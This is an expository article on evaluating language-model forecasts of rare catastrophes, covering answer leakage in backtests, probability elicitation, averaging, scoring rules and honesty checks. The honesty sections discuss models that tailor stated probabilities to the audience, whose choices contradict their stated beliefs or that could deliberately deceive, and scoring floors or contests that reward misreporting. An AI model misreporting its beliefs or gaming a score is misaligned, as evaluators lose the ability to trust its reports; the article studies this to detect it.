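A language model can turn news articles into thousands of forecasting questions, but the wording of these questions can reveal their answers, as Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) show in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*. News reports cover things that happened, and seldom mention a school that stayed open or a dam that held. One dataset of this kind asks whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand, so the detail gives away the answer. Paleka and colleagues subjectively estimate that over 90% of the dataset has this problem. They also trained a small 2021 model to answer from the wording alone. It got over 80% of the yes-or-no questions right, compared with 50% for guessing. On questions from the forecasting platforms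 Metaculus and Manifold, it got 55% and 59%.

The effect is severe for rare events. If the true rate is 1%, about ten events happen in 1,000 cases. If news articles lead to a question about every event but only one in twenty non-events, the set has about ten questions that resolve yes and fifty that resolve no. The observed rate is then 17%, and a model that correctly answered 1% every time would appear to understate the risk by a factor of 17.

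Some researchers add altered copies of each question that resolve the other way. This removes part of the shortcut, but the share of yes answers then depends on how many copies they write, so it can't be used to check probabilities of 1%. Writing a question for every country and month on the list avoids this problem because the list already includes the months when no event happened.

### Questions kept because they have resolved

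A backtest asks a model to forecast past events using only what was known before them, but the model can sometimes infer the answer from the fact that a question has already resolved. For example, a question written in 2021 might have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so the question could be included in a 2025 backtest. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model that knows the test is taking place in 2025 can infer that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. They found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset had resolved early in this way and needed no forecasting. In another, at least 10% were trivial for the same kind of reason.

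When a question about a catastrophe resolves before its deadline, the answer is usually yes. Suppose 200 questions each ask whether a different disaster will happen within ten years, and each disaster has a 1% chance of happening per year. After two years, about four of the disasters will have happened, and those questions will have resolved yes. The other 196 or so will still be open, because they can't resolve no until the deadline passes. An evaluator who collects only resolved questions will therefore find about four, all with the answer yes. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which the evaluator could by now verify every possible answer. For a question with a deadline, this means waiting until the deadline even if the disaster happens earlier.

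### Searches that return the future

Most forecasting systems search for information, so a backtest has to hide everything published after the forecast date, usually with a search engine's date filter. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's filter on 393 resolved Metaculus questions. A language model graded about 100 retrieved pages per question. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major information from after the cutoff, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. DuckDuckGo's filter did worse, at 81% and 55%.

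They then measured how leaks affected forecasts for 93 yes-or-no questions. With clean pages, the model's mean Brier score was 0.242, practically the same as with no pages. With pages that had major leaks, it was 0.108. This improvement is closer to the maximum effect of leaks than to their effect in a typical backtest, because every question had at least one page with the answer and the model saw the leaky pages without the clean ones.

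Some of the leaks were simple. A missile database first published in 2017 had continued to add launches, and an old article had a sidebar linking to newer articles. Rare-event questions are especially prone to a subtler leak, because most of them resolve no, and a model can infer that an event didn't happen if an up-to-date list of disasters omits it. For a question about whether the United States and Iran would be at war by 2024, the filter returned a timeline of their conflicts that ran to 2025 and included no war, so a model could infer the answer even though it wasn't stated on the page.

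Deleting pages that contain later facts does not prevent all leakage, because the order in which a search engine ranks old pages can also reveal later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only with the covid-19 pandemic.

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) instead requires the model to list every fact behind its forecast and the date each first became public. This exposes some leaks, but the absence of a war has no publication date, and a model may use information it doesn't list. El Lahib and colleagues recommend searching a copy of the web saved before the outcome, though they did not test how well this works. Even then, a present-day search engine shouldn't rank the results.

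Restricting search does not remove what the model learned in training. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, call this parametric leakage, as opposed to feature leakage, which comes through the information supplied with the question. The knowledge cutoff that developers publish is only a rough guide. Paleka and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o with an official cutoff of October 2023 could give the date of a presidential meeting in mid-November once they told it that its cutoff was November. They acknowledge that it may have guessed, because the press had already discussed a possible visit. The model's release date is a safer limit, provided nobody later adds news to its instructions.

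### Why a small leak does so much harm

A few leaked answers can greatly improve a model's score on rare-event questions, because nearly all of the score comes from the few questions that resolve yes. If a model answers 1% to each of 1,000 questions and ten of the events happen, its mean Brier score is 0.0099. If a search engine reveals five of those events and the model answers 100% for them, the score falls by about half, to 0.0050, although the model saw the answer to only one question in 200. If the 1,000 questions were coin flips forecast at 50%, five leaked answers would improve the score by 0.5%. Questions that resolve yes are also the most likely to leak, because people write thousands of web pages about a disaster and very few about an ordinary month.

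A leak can also hide miscalibration. Suppose the model answers 1% when 2% would be right, so 20 of 1,000 events happen, and ten of them leak. The other 990 forecasts imply 9.9 events and ten occur, so the model's low forecasts look almost perfectly calibrated. Deleting the ten leaked questions would produce the same false result. If the evaluator discovers a leak, the fix has to apply to questions regardless of their outcome, for example by dropping every question from the affected month.

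For the same reason, every question asked has to stay in the denominator, including those the model refused to answer. Even filters that seem harmless can bias the set. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2026) started with about 10,000 prediction-market questions and cut them to 392, partly by removing markets with little trading. There was good reason to cut, since the discarded questions included one about a daily coin flip. But people may trade more on a question about a disaster once the disaster looks likely, so a set chosen by trading volume could contain too many disasters.

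The way an evaluator fills in missing forecasts also affects measured calibration. ForecastBench enters 50% when a model fails to answer a question drawn from a dataset. That is reasonable for a question about share prices, but among 1,000 rare-event questions forecast at 1%, entering 50% for twenty missing answers would roughly double the number of events the model appears to predict. It is better to enter the base rate and report how many answers were missing.

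### Live questions and backtests

Asking about the future removes most of these problems, since web pages and training data can't contain an outcome that doesn't exist yet. *ForecastBench* scores only forecasts made before the answers were known. The main drawback of this approach is the wait, because a live test of one-year forecasts takes a year. If no catastrophe happens in that time, the evaluator can learn only from less severe events.

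Backtesting a language model on decades of past pandemics and wars is mostly uninformative, because the model's training data covers every famous disaster before its cutoff. Only events after the cutoff are useful, and Paleka and colleagues show that the gap between a model's cutoff and its release has been shrinking. A few months of history will rarely include a catastrophe, though several of those months may have ten or a hundred deaths. *AI forecasting in 2026* discusses several papers that used backtests to argue that language models match or beat superforecasters, and treats their results as inconclusive, partly because many of them report leaks.

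Backtests are still useful for finding faults with little effort, such as ambiguous questions or a model that assigns 5% to everything. Evaluators can also start them from several dates, which Paleka and colleagues recommend because one election or pandemic can affect most of the answers in a single period. The final estimate of calibration should come from live questions. Simulated worlds, which an evaluator can rerun, are a third option, but they also have limits.

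### What ForecastBench asks

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) is a natural place to look for rare events because it has the largest existing supply of live questions, a bank of 6,435. Of these, 2,060 came from four forecasting platforms and 4,375 from five datasets, including 3,220 from ACLED alone. Paleka and colleagues criticise the bank as heavily skewed towards security and defence. The skew is smaller in a test, because Karger and colleagues draw equal numbers of questions from each source, so about a ninth come from ACLED.

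The narrow wording of the dataset questions is a bigger limitation. They ask whether a share price will rise, whether a French weather station will record a warmer day, or whether a swimmer will still hold a world record. Each has up to eight deadlines, from a week to ten years away. One of the two ACLED templates does concern extremes, asking whether a country's 30-day count of some type of event will exceed ten times the sum of its recent monthly average and one. In a country with no recent events, eleven are enough for a yes, while a country that averages 100 a month needs more than 1,010. A yes therefore indicates a sudden surge, which could be anything from a handful of riots to a major war.

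The market questions seem more promising, since Dominus found that half of them had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. But a model may score well on these by copying the price, and many concern matters that are nearly settled. All the questions are also yes-or-no, as Good Judgment notes. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add quantile questions in the fall of 2026, which ask for the value that a quantity has a given chance of exceeding.

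A rare-event set could generate questions automatically and collect forecasts before the outcomes are known, as ForecastBench does. It would need to add fixed severity thresholds, such as 1,000 deaths, that are the same in every country, and sources on epidemics, industrial accidents and other hazards besides conflict. It would also need precursor questions, and enough cases at each level that several events can be expected. The prompt should not include market prices.

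### Checklist

Before collecting forecasts:

- Write the event, place, dates, threshold and data source into each question, along with the day on which the data will count as final. Death tolls often change for months afterwards. Say what happens if the source stops publishing.
- Fix the list of cases by a rule, and ask about every case on it.
- Label the clusters. All rungs for one country and month belong together, as do questions that one war or epidemic could decide.
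- State the assumption that connects the lower rungs to the catastrophe, and what would break it.

When collecting them:

- Record every forecast before its window opens, with the time, the exact model version, the prompt and whatever the model could look up. Give a copy to someone outside the project.
- Log refusals and failures, and decide in advance how to fill them in.

When resolving the questions:

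- Have two people or systems resolve each question separately, without seeing the forecasts. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1% to 5% for one automated method, and if 1% of the noes wrongly become yeses, the number of 1% events appears to double.
- Compare the noes with a second database. One missed disaster among a thousand quiet months is easy to overlook, and a spot check of a hundred would find it only about one time in ten.
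- Publish the whole set, including any question that turned out to be faulty and the reason for excluding it.

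## Obtaining the probability and checking that it is honest

The evaluator then has to get a probability from the model for each question. How the evaluator asks matters much more for rare events than for ordinary ones. Two reasonable ways of asking about the same disaster could produce 0.2% and 2%, and an evaluator who tried only one would not notice the difference.

### Ways to get a number

| Method | Example | Main problem near zero |
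|---|---|---|
| Stated percentage | "0.2%" | Rounding, or answers such as "under 1%" |
| Odds or "1 in N" | "1 in 500" | The format may itself push answers down |
| Token probabilities | The probability that the next word is "Yes" | They depend on wording as well as on the event |
| Repeated sampling | Ask fifty times and keep every answer | Different averages give very different results |
| Choice between bets | Pay 100 to receive 50,000 if the event happens | Choices also depend on attitudes to risk |

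A probability of 0.2% is the same as 1 in 500, but people don't always treat the two formats alike. According to a comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a forum post about the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the public's estimates of extinction risk were six orders of magnitude lower when given as odds than as percentages. The odds version also listed very unlikely events for comparison, which may explain much of the difference. Language models could respond differently, so an evaluator should ask some questions in both formats, in separate conversations. Comparing the answers also catches unit mistakes, such as writing 0.5 for 0.5% when the prompt asks for a number between 0 and 1.

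A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues against reading these token probabilities as probabilities of events, because they also reflect how people phrase things and what the answer is for. For example, if a model puts the risk of a pandemic at 2% and someone asks for its best guess about whether one will happen, it should answer "no" every time. Neither the probability of the token "Yes" nor a thousand repeated answers would reveal the 2%.

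Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, adds up the probabilities of phrases with the same meaning, then uses cases with known probabilities to convert the total into an estimate. In a medical example, a model assigns 45% to "urgent review" and 15% to "immediate escalation" under one prompt, but 20% and 40% under an equivalent prompt. The most likely phrase changes, while the total for urgent care stays at 60%. In tests on economic and financial text, the method worked better than the percentages the models printed. Few disaster questions have known probabilities, so the conversion would have to come from other kinds of question.

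Another method, from *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025), averages the percentages a model might output, weighting each by its token probability. If the token probabilities are 70% for "1%", 20% for "2%" and 10% for "5%", the average is 1.6%. The average can't fall below the smallest percentage included in it, so this method does not remove a floor on the model's outputs.

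### What format, wording and reasoning change

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, asked 15 model configurations how likely a statement about an everyday scene was to be true, before and after they learned a new fact. The experiment compared a single estimate with five estimates that the model weighted itself. Using five estimates reduced the share of answers at exactly 0% or 100% by between 6.5 and 39 percentage points, which would help with rare events, where an answer of zero is almost never justified. But it also made some models respond less to the new fact, by up to 13.7 points. In a smaller test of two OpenAI models, asking for reasoning before a single estimate reduced the share of 0% and 100% answers from 13% to 9% in one model and from 18% to 11% in the other.

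Estimates also moved less in 13 of the 15 configurations, by 2.0 to 8.9 points, when Jhang introduced the fact with "Someone said that" instead of presenting it as something learned. Discounting hearsay is reasonable, but an evaluator who supplies news summaries should phrase them the same way for every question. The scenes have no correct probabilities, so the experiment can't show which format is more accurate. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) tested 20 preregistered hypotheses, and its main result was that asking for several estimates does not consistently reduce bias.

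*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* tested the effect of reasoning by asking 241 models the same question at every reasoning setting they offered. Compared with medium reasoning, maximum reasoning barely changed the estimate but raised the upper end of the models' 90% intervals by 2.7 percentage points.

None of these experiments measured what makes a model answer 0.1% rather than 1%. An evaluator can investigate this for a particular model by asking it about fifty of the test questions in two or three formats and calculating the ratio between its answers to each question. Subtracting the answers would hide a tenfold difference, because 0.1% and 1% are less than one percentage point apart.

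### Rounding and floors

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes how people say 50% when they mean 47%, and listeners treat multiples of five as approximate. Jhang cites earlier work that found the same preference for multiples of five in language models' stated confidence. Rounding 47% to 50% does little harm, but rounding 0.2% to 1% multiplies the stated risk by five. If a model gives a probability of 1% for each of 1,000 events whose true probability is 0.1%, its forecasts imply ten events when we would expect one.

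Sometimes the software around the model imposes the floor. The forecasting pipeline behind *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) raises every forecast below 5% to 5%, partly to keep the logarithmic score finite. A pandemic forecast of 0.5% would become 5%, ten times as high. An evaluator should therefore save the model's raw answer as well as the system's final output.

The prompt can make small answers easier to give. In the existential-risk study, the prompt allowed models to use as many decimal places as they needed. If a model still answers "less than 1%", the evaluator should record that as a range and ask again for a number, rather than enter 1%, which the model did not forecast. A simple control is to ask for the chance of ten heads in a row from a fair coin, which is about 0.1%. If a model gets this right but never goes below 1% for a disaster, the cause is something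 other than an inability to write small numbers.

### Five samples, four answers

The same model often gives different answers to the same question. In the existential-risk study, a single run had a reliability of 0.54. This means about half the variation in answers came from differences between models and settings, and the rest came from chance differences between runs. Averaging five runs raised reliability to 0.85.

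For small probabilities, the choice of average matters a great deal. Suppose five samples give 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.5%, 1% and 5%. The mean of log-odds converts each probability *p* to ln[*p*/(1 − *p*)], averages the results and converts back. The harmonic mean averages the values of 1/*p* and inverts the result. The last two columns show the effect of changing one sample.

| Method | Original five samples | Lowest becomes 0.0001% | Highest becomes 20% |
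|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.31% | 1.31% | 4.31% |
| Median | 0.50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| Mean of log-odds | 0.27% | 0.11% | 0.36% |
| Harmonic mean | 0.04% | 0.0005% | 0.04% |

If the model gave these five answers to each of 1,000 questions, the expected number of events would be 13 using the mean, five using the median and about three using the mean of log-odds. If five events happened, an evaluator could report that the model overstated the risk, got it right or understated it, depending only on which average they used.

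A single sample of zero makes the mean of log-odds zero as well, a convention that *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) adopts for all its averages. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) enters 50% for a failed run, which can distort the average as much in the other direction. If a sixth run failed here and was entered as 50%, the mean would rise from 1.3% to 9.4% and the mean of log-odds from 0.27% to 0.71%, so it is better to leave failed runs out of the average.

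Results on ordinary questions don't settle which average to use. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) combined ten forecasts per question and got Brier scores of 0.1140 with the mean and 0.1138 with the median. According to *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026), the case for the mean of log-odds assumes that the forecasts are well calibrated and conditionally independent. Five samples from one model may not be conditionally independent, because they share their training, and their calibration is what the evaluator wants to test. Whether or not those assumptions hold, the Brier score of the mean probability is never worse than the average Brier score of the separate samples.

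The mean also suits a test of how people use the model. If each user asks once and acts on the answer, users' forecasts imply, on average, a number of events equal to the sum of the means. If the system being tested reports a median, evaluators should use the median. They should choose which to use before seeing any outcomes, and publish all the samples.

### Changing the audience and the stakes

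An honest probability should not depend on who asks or what answer they hope for. To check this, the evaluator can ask the same question about a reactor accident while posing as a neutral researcher, a plant manager hoping for reassurance, and a campaigner who wants the plant closed. The evaluator can also add that a billion-dollar decision depends on the answer. This shouldn't change the probability either, because higher stakes justify more precautions but don't make an accident more likely.

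To tell a real shift from noise, the evaluator has to sample each version repeatedly. Suppose a model's answers to one question have a standard deviation of 0.5 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about three either way. With 20 samples per version, the standard error of the difference is 0.5 × √(2/20), or 0.16. A twofold shift would be hard to distinguish from noise, but the test would detect a threefold shift more than 80% of the time.

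In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a mild version of this test with medical diagnoses. In one prompt, they told the model that it would be scored by squared error, a rule that rewards honesty. For DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 at two reasoning levels, switching from the standard prompt to this one changed the answers about as much as repeating the same prompt did. Llama-4 Scout's answers changed much more.

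If the estimate shifts by more than the noise, something besides the evidence is affecting it. The shift may still be legitimate if the prompt contains information, as when a manager asks about an accident because they may have noticed a fault. Passing this test doesn't prove that the estimate is honest, because a model that gives everyone the same reassuring 0.1% would pass. Agreement between models doesn't prove it either. In the existential-risk study, the 241 models had a median estimate of 10%, and the middle 90% of them fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for AI researchers who answered the same question. The study concludes that the models were probably echoing their training data, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters.

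### Comparing the number with the reasoning

If a model writes out its reasoning, the evaluator can remove the final number and ask a person or another model what probability the argument supports. If the reasoning supports 3% but the model answered 0.3%, the gap needs an explanation. Agreement between the two numbers is weaker evidence, because a model can write an argument to fit its answer. Xu and colleagues warn that agents sometimes reach conclusions their earlier steps don't support, which is especially hard to notice in forecasting because nobody knows the outcome yet.

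Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a model's reasoning affects the probability it gives. They had two models write several separate passages of reasoning about each case, then sampled several probabilities after each passage. Differences between the passages accounted for about half the variation in a model's answers to a case. The reasoning therefore influences the answer, and a model can report its probability honestly in two runs but give different answers because it reasoned differently.

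### Bets and precautions

A model's stated probability should also match the choices it makes when their results depend on the event. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) shows how to turn one probability into several equivalent choices. For a threshold of 1%, the model could be offered a precaution that costs 100 and prevents a loss of 10,000 if the event happens, and separately a contract that costs 100 and pays 10,000 if the event happens. The 10,000 is the cost divided by the threshold, or 100/0.01. Someone who cares only about average gains and losses should accept both offers if the probability is above 1% and refuse both if it is below. The evaluator asks for the probability in a separate conversation that doesn't mention the choices.

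Suppose a model states a probability of 0.1%. If it buys the precaution but refuses the contract, its choices may reflect risk aversion. If it accepts both, it is acting as if the probability were at least 1%, ten times what it stated. Repeating the choices with thresholds of 0.01%, 0.1% and 10% shows roughly where its answers change.

Smolin and Wilder compared stated probabilities with 13 yes-or-no decisions in kidney-disease screening, the party game Werewolf and predictions of social science experiments. For the best models, the stated probability predicted the other answers more than 90% as well as an estimate of the model's belief based on all its other responses did. Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision in another form. The lowest decision threshold was 5%, so these results don't show whether a model that states 0.1%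 acts as if the probability were 0.1% or 1%.

A mismatch can also come from poor decision-making. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) recorded 161 occasions when an agent's preferred action changed from the best one to a worse one. In 66 of them, all six of the agent's reports about its current situation stayed correct.

Yamin and colleagues add a check for events common enough to have outcomes. If a model gives a set of patients the same probability of having a disease but diagnoses it more often in those who turn out to have it, its choices contain information that its stated probability leaves out. They found this in all 16 combinations of model and medical dataset. Adding the model's choice to its stated probability reduced the error in predicting the diagnosis by about 15% on average for Llama-4 Scout and by 5% to 6% for the other models, with wide margins of error.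 They warn that such tests can't rule out deliberate deception, because a sufficiently sophisticated model could make choices that match a false probability.

### Signals from inside the model

An evaluator with access to a model's internal activations can train a probe, a small classifier that makes predictions from them. If the probe indicates a higher risk than the model's stated probability, the activations may contain information that the stated probability doesn't reflect. But Yamin and colleagues point out that many probes need labelled examples, which bring in information from outside the model. The probe may therefore have learned something from the labels that the model never used. The need for labels is a bigger problem for rare events, because 1,000 questions about 1% events provide only about ten positive examples. A probe trained on common events instead might not work on rare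 ones.

A probe's result would be more convincing if it predicted the model's choices of precaution better than the stated probability did. Combining tests also makes the evidence more convincing. For example, if the stated probability falls whenever the user wants reassurance, but the model still recommends the same precautions, noise is an unlikely explanation.

### Training with proper scores

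Developers can reward honest probabilities during training. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) explains that the usual reward for a correct answer encourages a model to guess when it is unsure. The method in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state its confidence along with its answer, and adds a proper score for that confidence to the reward.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) applied this approach to world events in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. They trained copies of the open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 news questions, using a different proper score for each copy. The model produced eight forecasts for each question, and training made the better-scoring ones more likely. On 965 new questions, the Brier score improved from 0.186 to between 0.165 and 0.173. The average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies fell from 0.110 to 0.043 after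 training with the logarithmic score, and to 0.057 after training with the Brier score. Most of the comparisons used a single training run, so small differences between the copies may be due to chance.

In these training questions, 27% of the events happened. The model would have learned much less from rare events. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1% and the model produces forecasts of 1% and 0.1%. If the event doesn't happen, the Brier score favours the 0.1% forecast by 0.0001. If it does, the score favours the 1% forecast by 0.018, about 180 times as much. The 1% forecast scores better on average, but in 99 cases out of 100 the training rewards the lower one. If 140 of the 7,076 questions had been about such events, there would have been about a one in four chance that none of the events happened, and the model would then have learned from them only to lower its forecasts.

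The honest forecast's average advantage is also tiny, at 0.00008 per question. On a question with a true probability of 50%, answering 50% instead of 60% gains 0.01, more than a hundred times as much. The logarithmic score gives more weight to small probabilities, but Turtel and colleagues treated every forecast below 0.1% as 0.1%, so the model gained nothing by distinguishing 0.1% from 0.001%.

Another kind of floor can reward dishonesty. *AlphaBet* (2026) analyses a logarithmic score that replaces the probability given to the actual outcome with 0.1% if it is lower. A forecaster who believes 0.05% then does best by reporting zero, which scores slightly better than 0.05% if the event doesn't occur and no worse if it does. Reporting zero has a better expected score than honesty for any belief below about 0.27%. Wrongly resolved questions can instead reward reporting too high a probability.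 If 1% of the noes are recorded as yeses, a model whose honest probability is 0.1% gets the best expected score by reporting 1.1%.

### Contests reward bold bets

Even with a proper score, a contest that rewards only first place can discourage honesty. Suppose a war has a 10% chance of breaking out, and twenty questions will all resolve yes if it does and no if it doesn't. Three forecasters answer 0%, 10% and 100% to every question. Their expected Brier scores are 0.10, 0.09 and 0.90, so the honest forecaster has the lowest, which is best. But the forecaster who answered 0% wins if there is no war, and the one who answered 100% wins if there is, so the honest forecaster never comes first.

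Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 forecasting contest, who set out "to maximize my probability of winning" instead of making each answer as accurate as possible. They consider it unclear whether current language models do this, since the models' answers are not very consistent. A developer can also favor winning over accuracy without intending to, by testing thirty versions of a model on one year's questions and releasing the top scorer. If the year was peaceful, that version will probably put the risk of war too low.

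## Choosing a scoring rule and a reference forecast

The choice of proper scoring rule can change an evaluation's conclusions. Researchers often find that it makes little difference, but they have usually compared only a few popular rules. When Merkle and Steyvers applied a much wider family of rules to forecasts of world events in *Choosing a strictly proper scoring rule*, their conclusions varied greatly with the rule. For rare events, even the Brier and logarithmic scores can disagree.

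### Errors near zero

Suppose each event has a true probability *q* of 1%. The table shows the expected penalty for stating a different probability *p*, which is how much worse a forecaster would score on average than by stating 1%.

| Stated probability | Expected Brier penalty | Expected logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0001 | infinite |
| 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 2% | 0.0001 | 0.003 |
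| 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 |

The Brier penalty is (*p* − *q*)², so stating 0% costs exactly as much as stating 2%. The logarithmic penalty is

*q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln[(1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)].

For a stated 0.1%, this is 0.01 × ln 10 + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999), or about 0.014. Most of it comes from the ratio between the true and stated probabilities. An evaluator could score that ratio directly in a simulation with known probabilities, but for real questions only the outcomes can be observed.

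Jewson (2018), in *The problem with the Brier score*, argues that meteorologists should stop using the Brier score because it can favor a forecast of zero for an event that is possible. If an event has a true probability of 1 in 1,000, a forecast of zero gets a better expected Brier score than a forecast of 1 in 400. Jewson considers the zero a failure and the 1 in 400 a reasonable attempt, and recommends using the likelihood instead, which is the probability the forecasts gave to all the observed outcomes. The logarithm of the likelihood is the total logarithmic score.

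The likelihood favours the nonzero forecast only in samples with at least one event, although Jewson also says that it does so in every sample. If each event has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, a set of 500 questions has no events 61% of the time, and a forecaster who always answers zero then gets a perfect score under either rule.

Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, base the choice of scoring rule on how people will use the forecasts. If a forecast determines whether an alarm goes out, wrongly ruling out an earthquake could lead to deaths, and they suggest this is a reason to use the logarithmic score. They consider the Brier score suitable where overconfidence is less dangerous.

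### Telling two forecasts apart

The penalties in the table have different units, so their sizes can't show which score is more sensitive. It is fairer to compare the number of independent questions needed with each score to tell a correct forecast of 1% from a stated forecast of 0.1%.

Under the Brier score, the 1% forecast does worse by 0.000099 each time the event doesn't happen and better by 0.0179 each time it does. The difference has an average of 0.000081 and a standard deviation of 0.00179. The average equals two standard errors when

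*n* = (2 × 0.00179/0.000081)² ≈ 2,000.

Under the logarithmic score, the average difference is 0.0141 and the standard deviation is 0.230, so it takes about 1,100 questions for the average difference to equal two standard errors. Even with that many, the observed difference would exceed two standard errors only about half the time.

The logarithmic score has this advantage because its break-even point is lower, not because it uses more information. Serafini and colleagues show that if each forecaster uses one probability for all questions, the difference between their scores depends only on how many events happen. The 1% forecast gets the better Brier score if more than 0.55% of the events happen, and the better logarithmic score if more than 0.39% do. A true rate of 1% is further from 0.39% than from 0.55%, so fewer questions are enough with the logarithmic score.

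If the true rate were 0.1%, the logarithmic score's lower break-even point would be a disadvantage. If no events happened, the exact 95% interval for the event rate would fall below the Brier break-even point after about 670 questions, but below the logarithmic one only after about 940.

In an example from Serafini and colleagues, one forecaster gives each of 10,000 places a 0.1% chance of an earthquake, and another gives each a third of that. A comparison using exact intervals favors the higher forecast only if there are 13 or more earthquakes, and the lower one only if there are fewer than two. If 0.1% is correct, 13 or more will occur only about one time in five, so the comparison will most likely be inconclusive.

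Comparing average scores is therefore a slow way to find miscalibration. If a model gives each event a 0.1% probability and the true rate is 1%, counting the events across about 530 questions would reveal the error 90% of the time.

### When one event decides the ranking

The main objection to the logarithmic score is that a single event can outweigh all the others. Suppose ten events happen. Model A gave each of them 2%, while model B gave nine of them 3% and the tenth 0.01%. The models score equally on the questions that resolved no. Relative to A, B gains 9 × ln 1.5 = 3.6 on the nine events but loses ln 200 = 5.3 on the tenth, so A has the better logarithmic score. B has the better Brier score, totaling 9.47 on the ten events to A's 9.60. If the tenth event was resolved yes by mistake, that error alone put A ahead on the logarithmic score.

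Extreme forecasts also make the logarithmic score noisier. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) compared several statistical prediction methods and found much wider error bars for the logarithmic score in some conditions, because some methods often produced extreme predictions, but the conclusions were largely the same as under the Brier score.

A stated probability of zero is even worse, because the score is minus infinity if the event happens, as *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes. One such answer puts a model last no matter how well it did on the other questions, even if it had only rounded 0.04% to 0.0%.

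Defenders of the logarithmic score reply that the heavy penalty is deserved, because someone who relied on B's 0.01% would have had little reason to prepare for the tenth event. The score also measures evidence directly, since the difference between two forecasters' total scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. For example, the rival who gave 30% to a Millennium Prize solution gained ln 0.30 − ln 0.05 = ln 6 ≈ 1.79 over the forecasters who gave 5%. *QSL Comparison* reports that no other scoring rule is consistent with using likelihood ratios to update the weights of different forecasters.

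It also reports an objection from Friedman, who argued that a score should reward forecasts for being close to the truth, as measured by some distance. Friedman proved that the Brier score does this and conjectured that the logarithmic score does not. Nau replied that the requirement is difficult to justify. The Brier score's measure of distance is hard to defend for catastrophes, because it treats 0% and 2% as equally good forecasts when the true probability is 1%.

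None of these replies solves the problem of forecasts rounded to zero. Building a floor into the score creates a new incentive to report zero, so it is better to ask the model again for a number above zero when collecting the forecasts. An evaluator can also calculate the logarithmic score without the event with the largest penalty. If the ranking changes, the evaluator should report the change and describe that event.

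### Rare questions in a mixed test

Average scores give rare events little weight because a forecaster who knows only the base rate *b* gets a Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*), which is close to zero when *b* is small. Paleka and colleagues illustrate this with 50 questions that have a base rate of 50% and 50 that have a base rate of 5%. One forecaster predicts the 5% questions perfectly, which improves its score on them from 0.0475 to 0, but knows only the base rate for the 50% questions. Its overall score is 0.125. Another forecaster knows only the base rate for the 5% questions but improves its score on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15. It ranks first, with an overall score of about 0.10.

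The logarithmic score reduces this imbalance but does not remove it. In an equal mix of 50% and 1% questions, the 1% questions account for 3.8% of the base-rate forecaster's total Brier score and 7.5% of its total logarithmic score. If the 1% questions are replaced with 0.1% questions, these shares fall to 0.4% and 1.1%. A developer who selects models by their average score on such a mix selects almost entirely for skill on the 50% questions.

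### Wrong resolutions

Mistakes in the recorded outcomes can make a cautious forecaster score better than an accurate one. Paleka and colleagues analyse a set of questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Each recorded outcome has a probability *η* of being wrong. A forecaster who states the true probabilities then gets a worse expected logarithmic score than one who clamps them, which means raising every forecast below some limit *t* to *t* and lowering every forecast above 1 − *t* to 1 − *t*. The best limit is

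*t* = 2*η*/(1 + 2*η*).

If 1% of the outcomes are wrong, the best limit is about 2%. Clamping at that limit doubles every forecast of 1% and multiplies every forecast of 0.1% by 20. The gain in this example is only 0.0002 per question, because few questions have probabilities near 0 or 1.

The effect is much larger in a set containing only rare events. If the true probability is always 0.1% and 1% of the noes become yeses, the honest answer of 0.1% gets a logarithmic score 27% worse than the best-scoring answer of 1.1%, but a Brier score only about 1% worse.

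An evaluator can limit the damage by rechecking every recorded yes before scoring. In this example, 1,000 questions would have about eleven recorded yeses, and about ten of those would be mistakes. The noes also need checking for missed events, or every correction will lower the observed rate.

### The Brier skill score

A Brier score of 0.0099 sounds excellent, but a forecaster who says 1% every time gets that score if 1% of the events happen. The Brier skill score makes the comparison explicit:

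skill score = 1 − (forecast's Brier score / reference forecast's Brier score).

A perfect forecast scores 1, a forecast no better than the reference scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The same formula works with the logarithmic score. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) uses a version in which the historical base rate scores 0. It describes the logarithmic score as preferable for rare events because that score is more sensitive to small probabilities.

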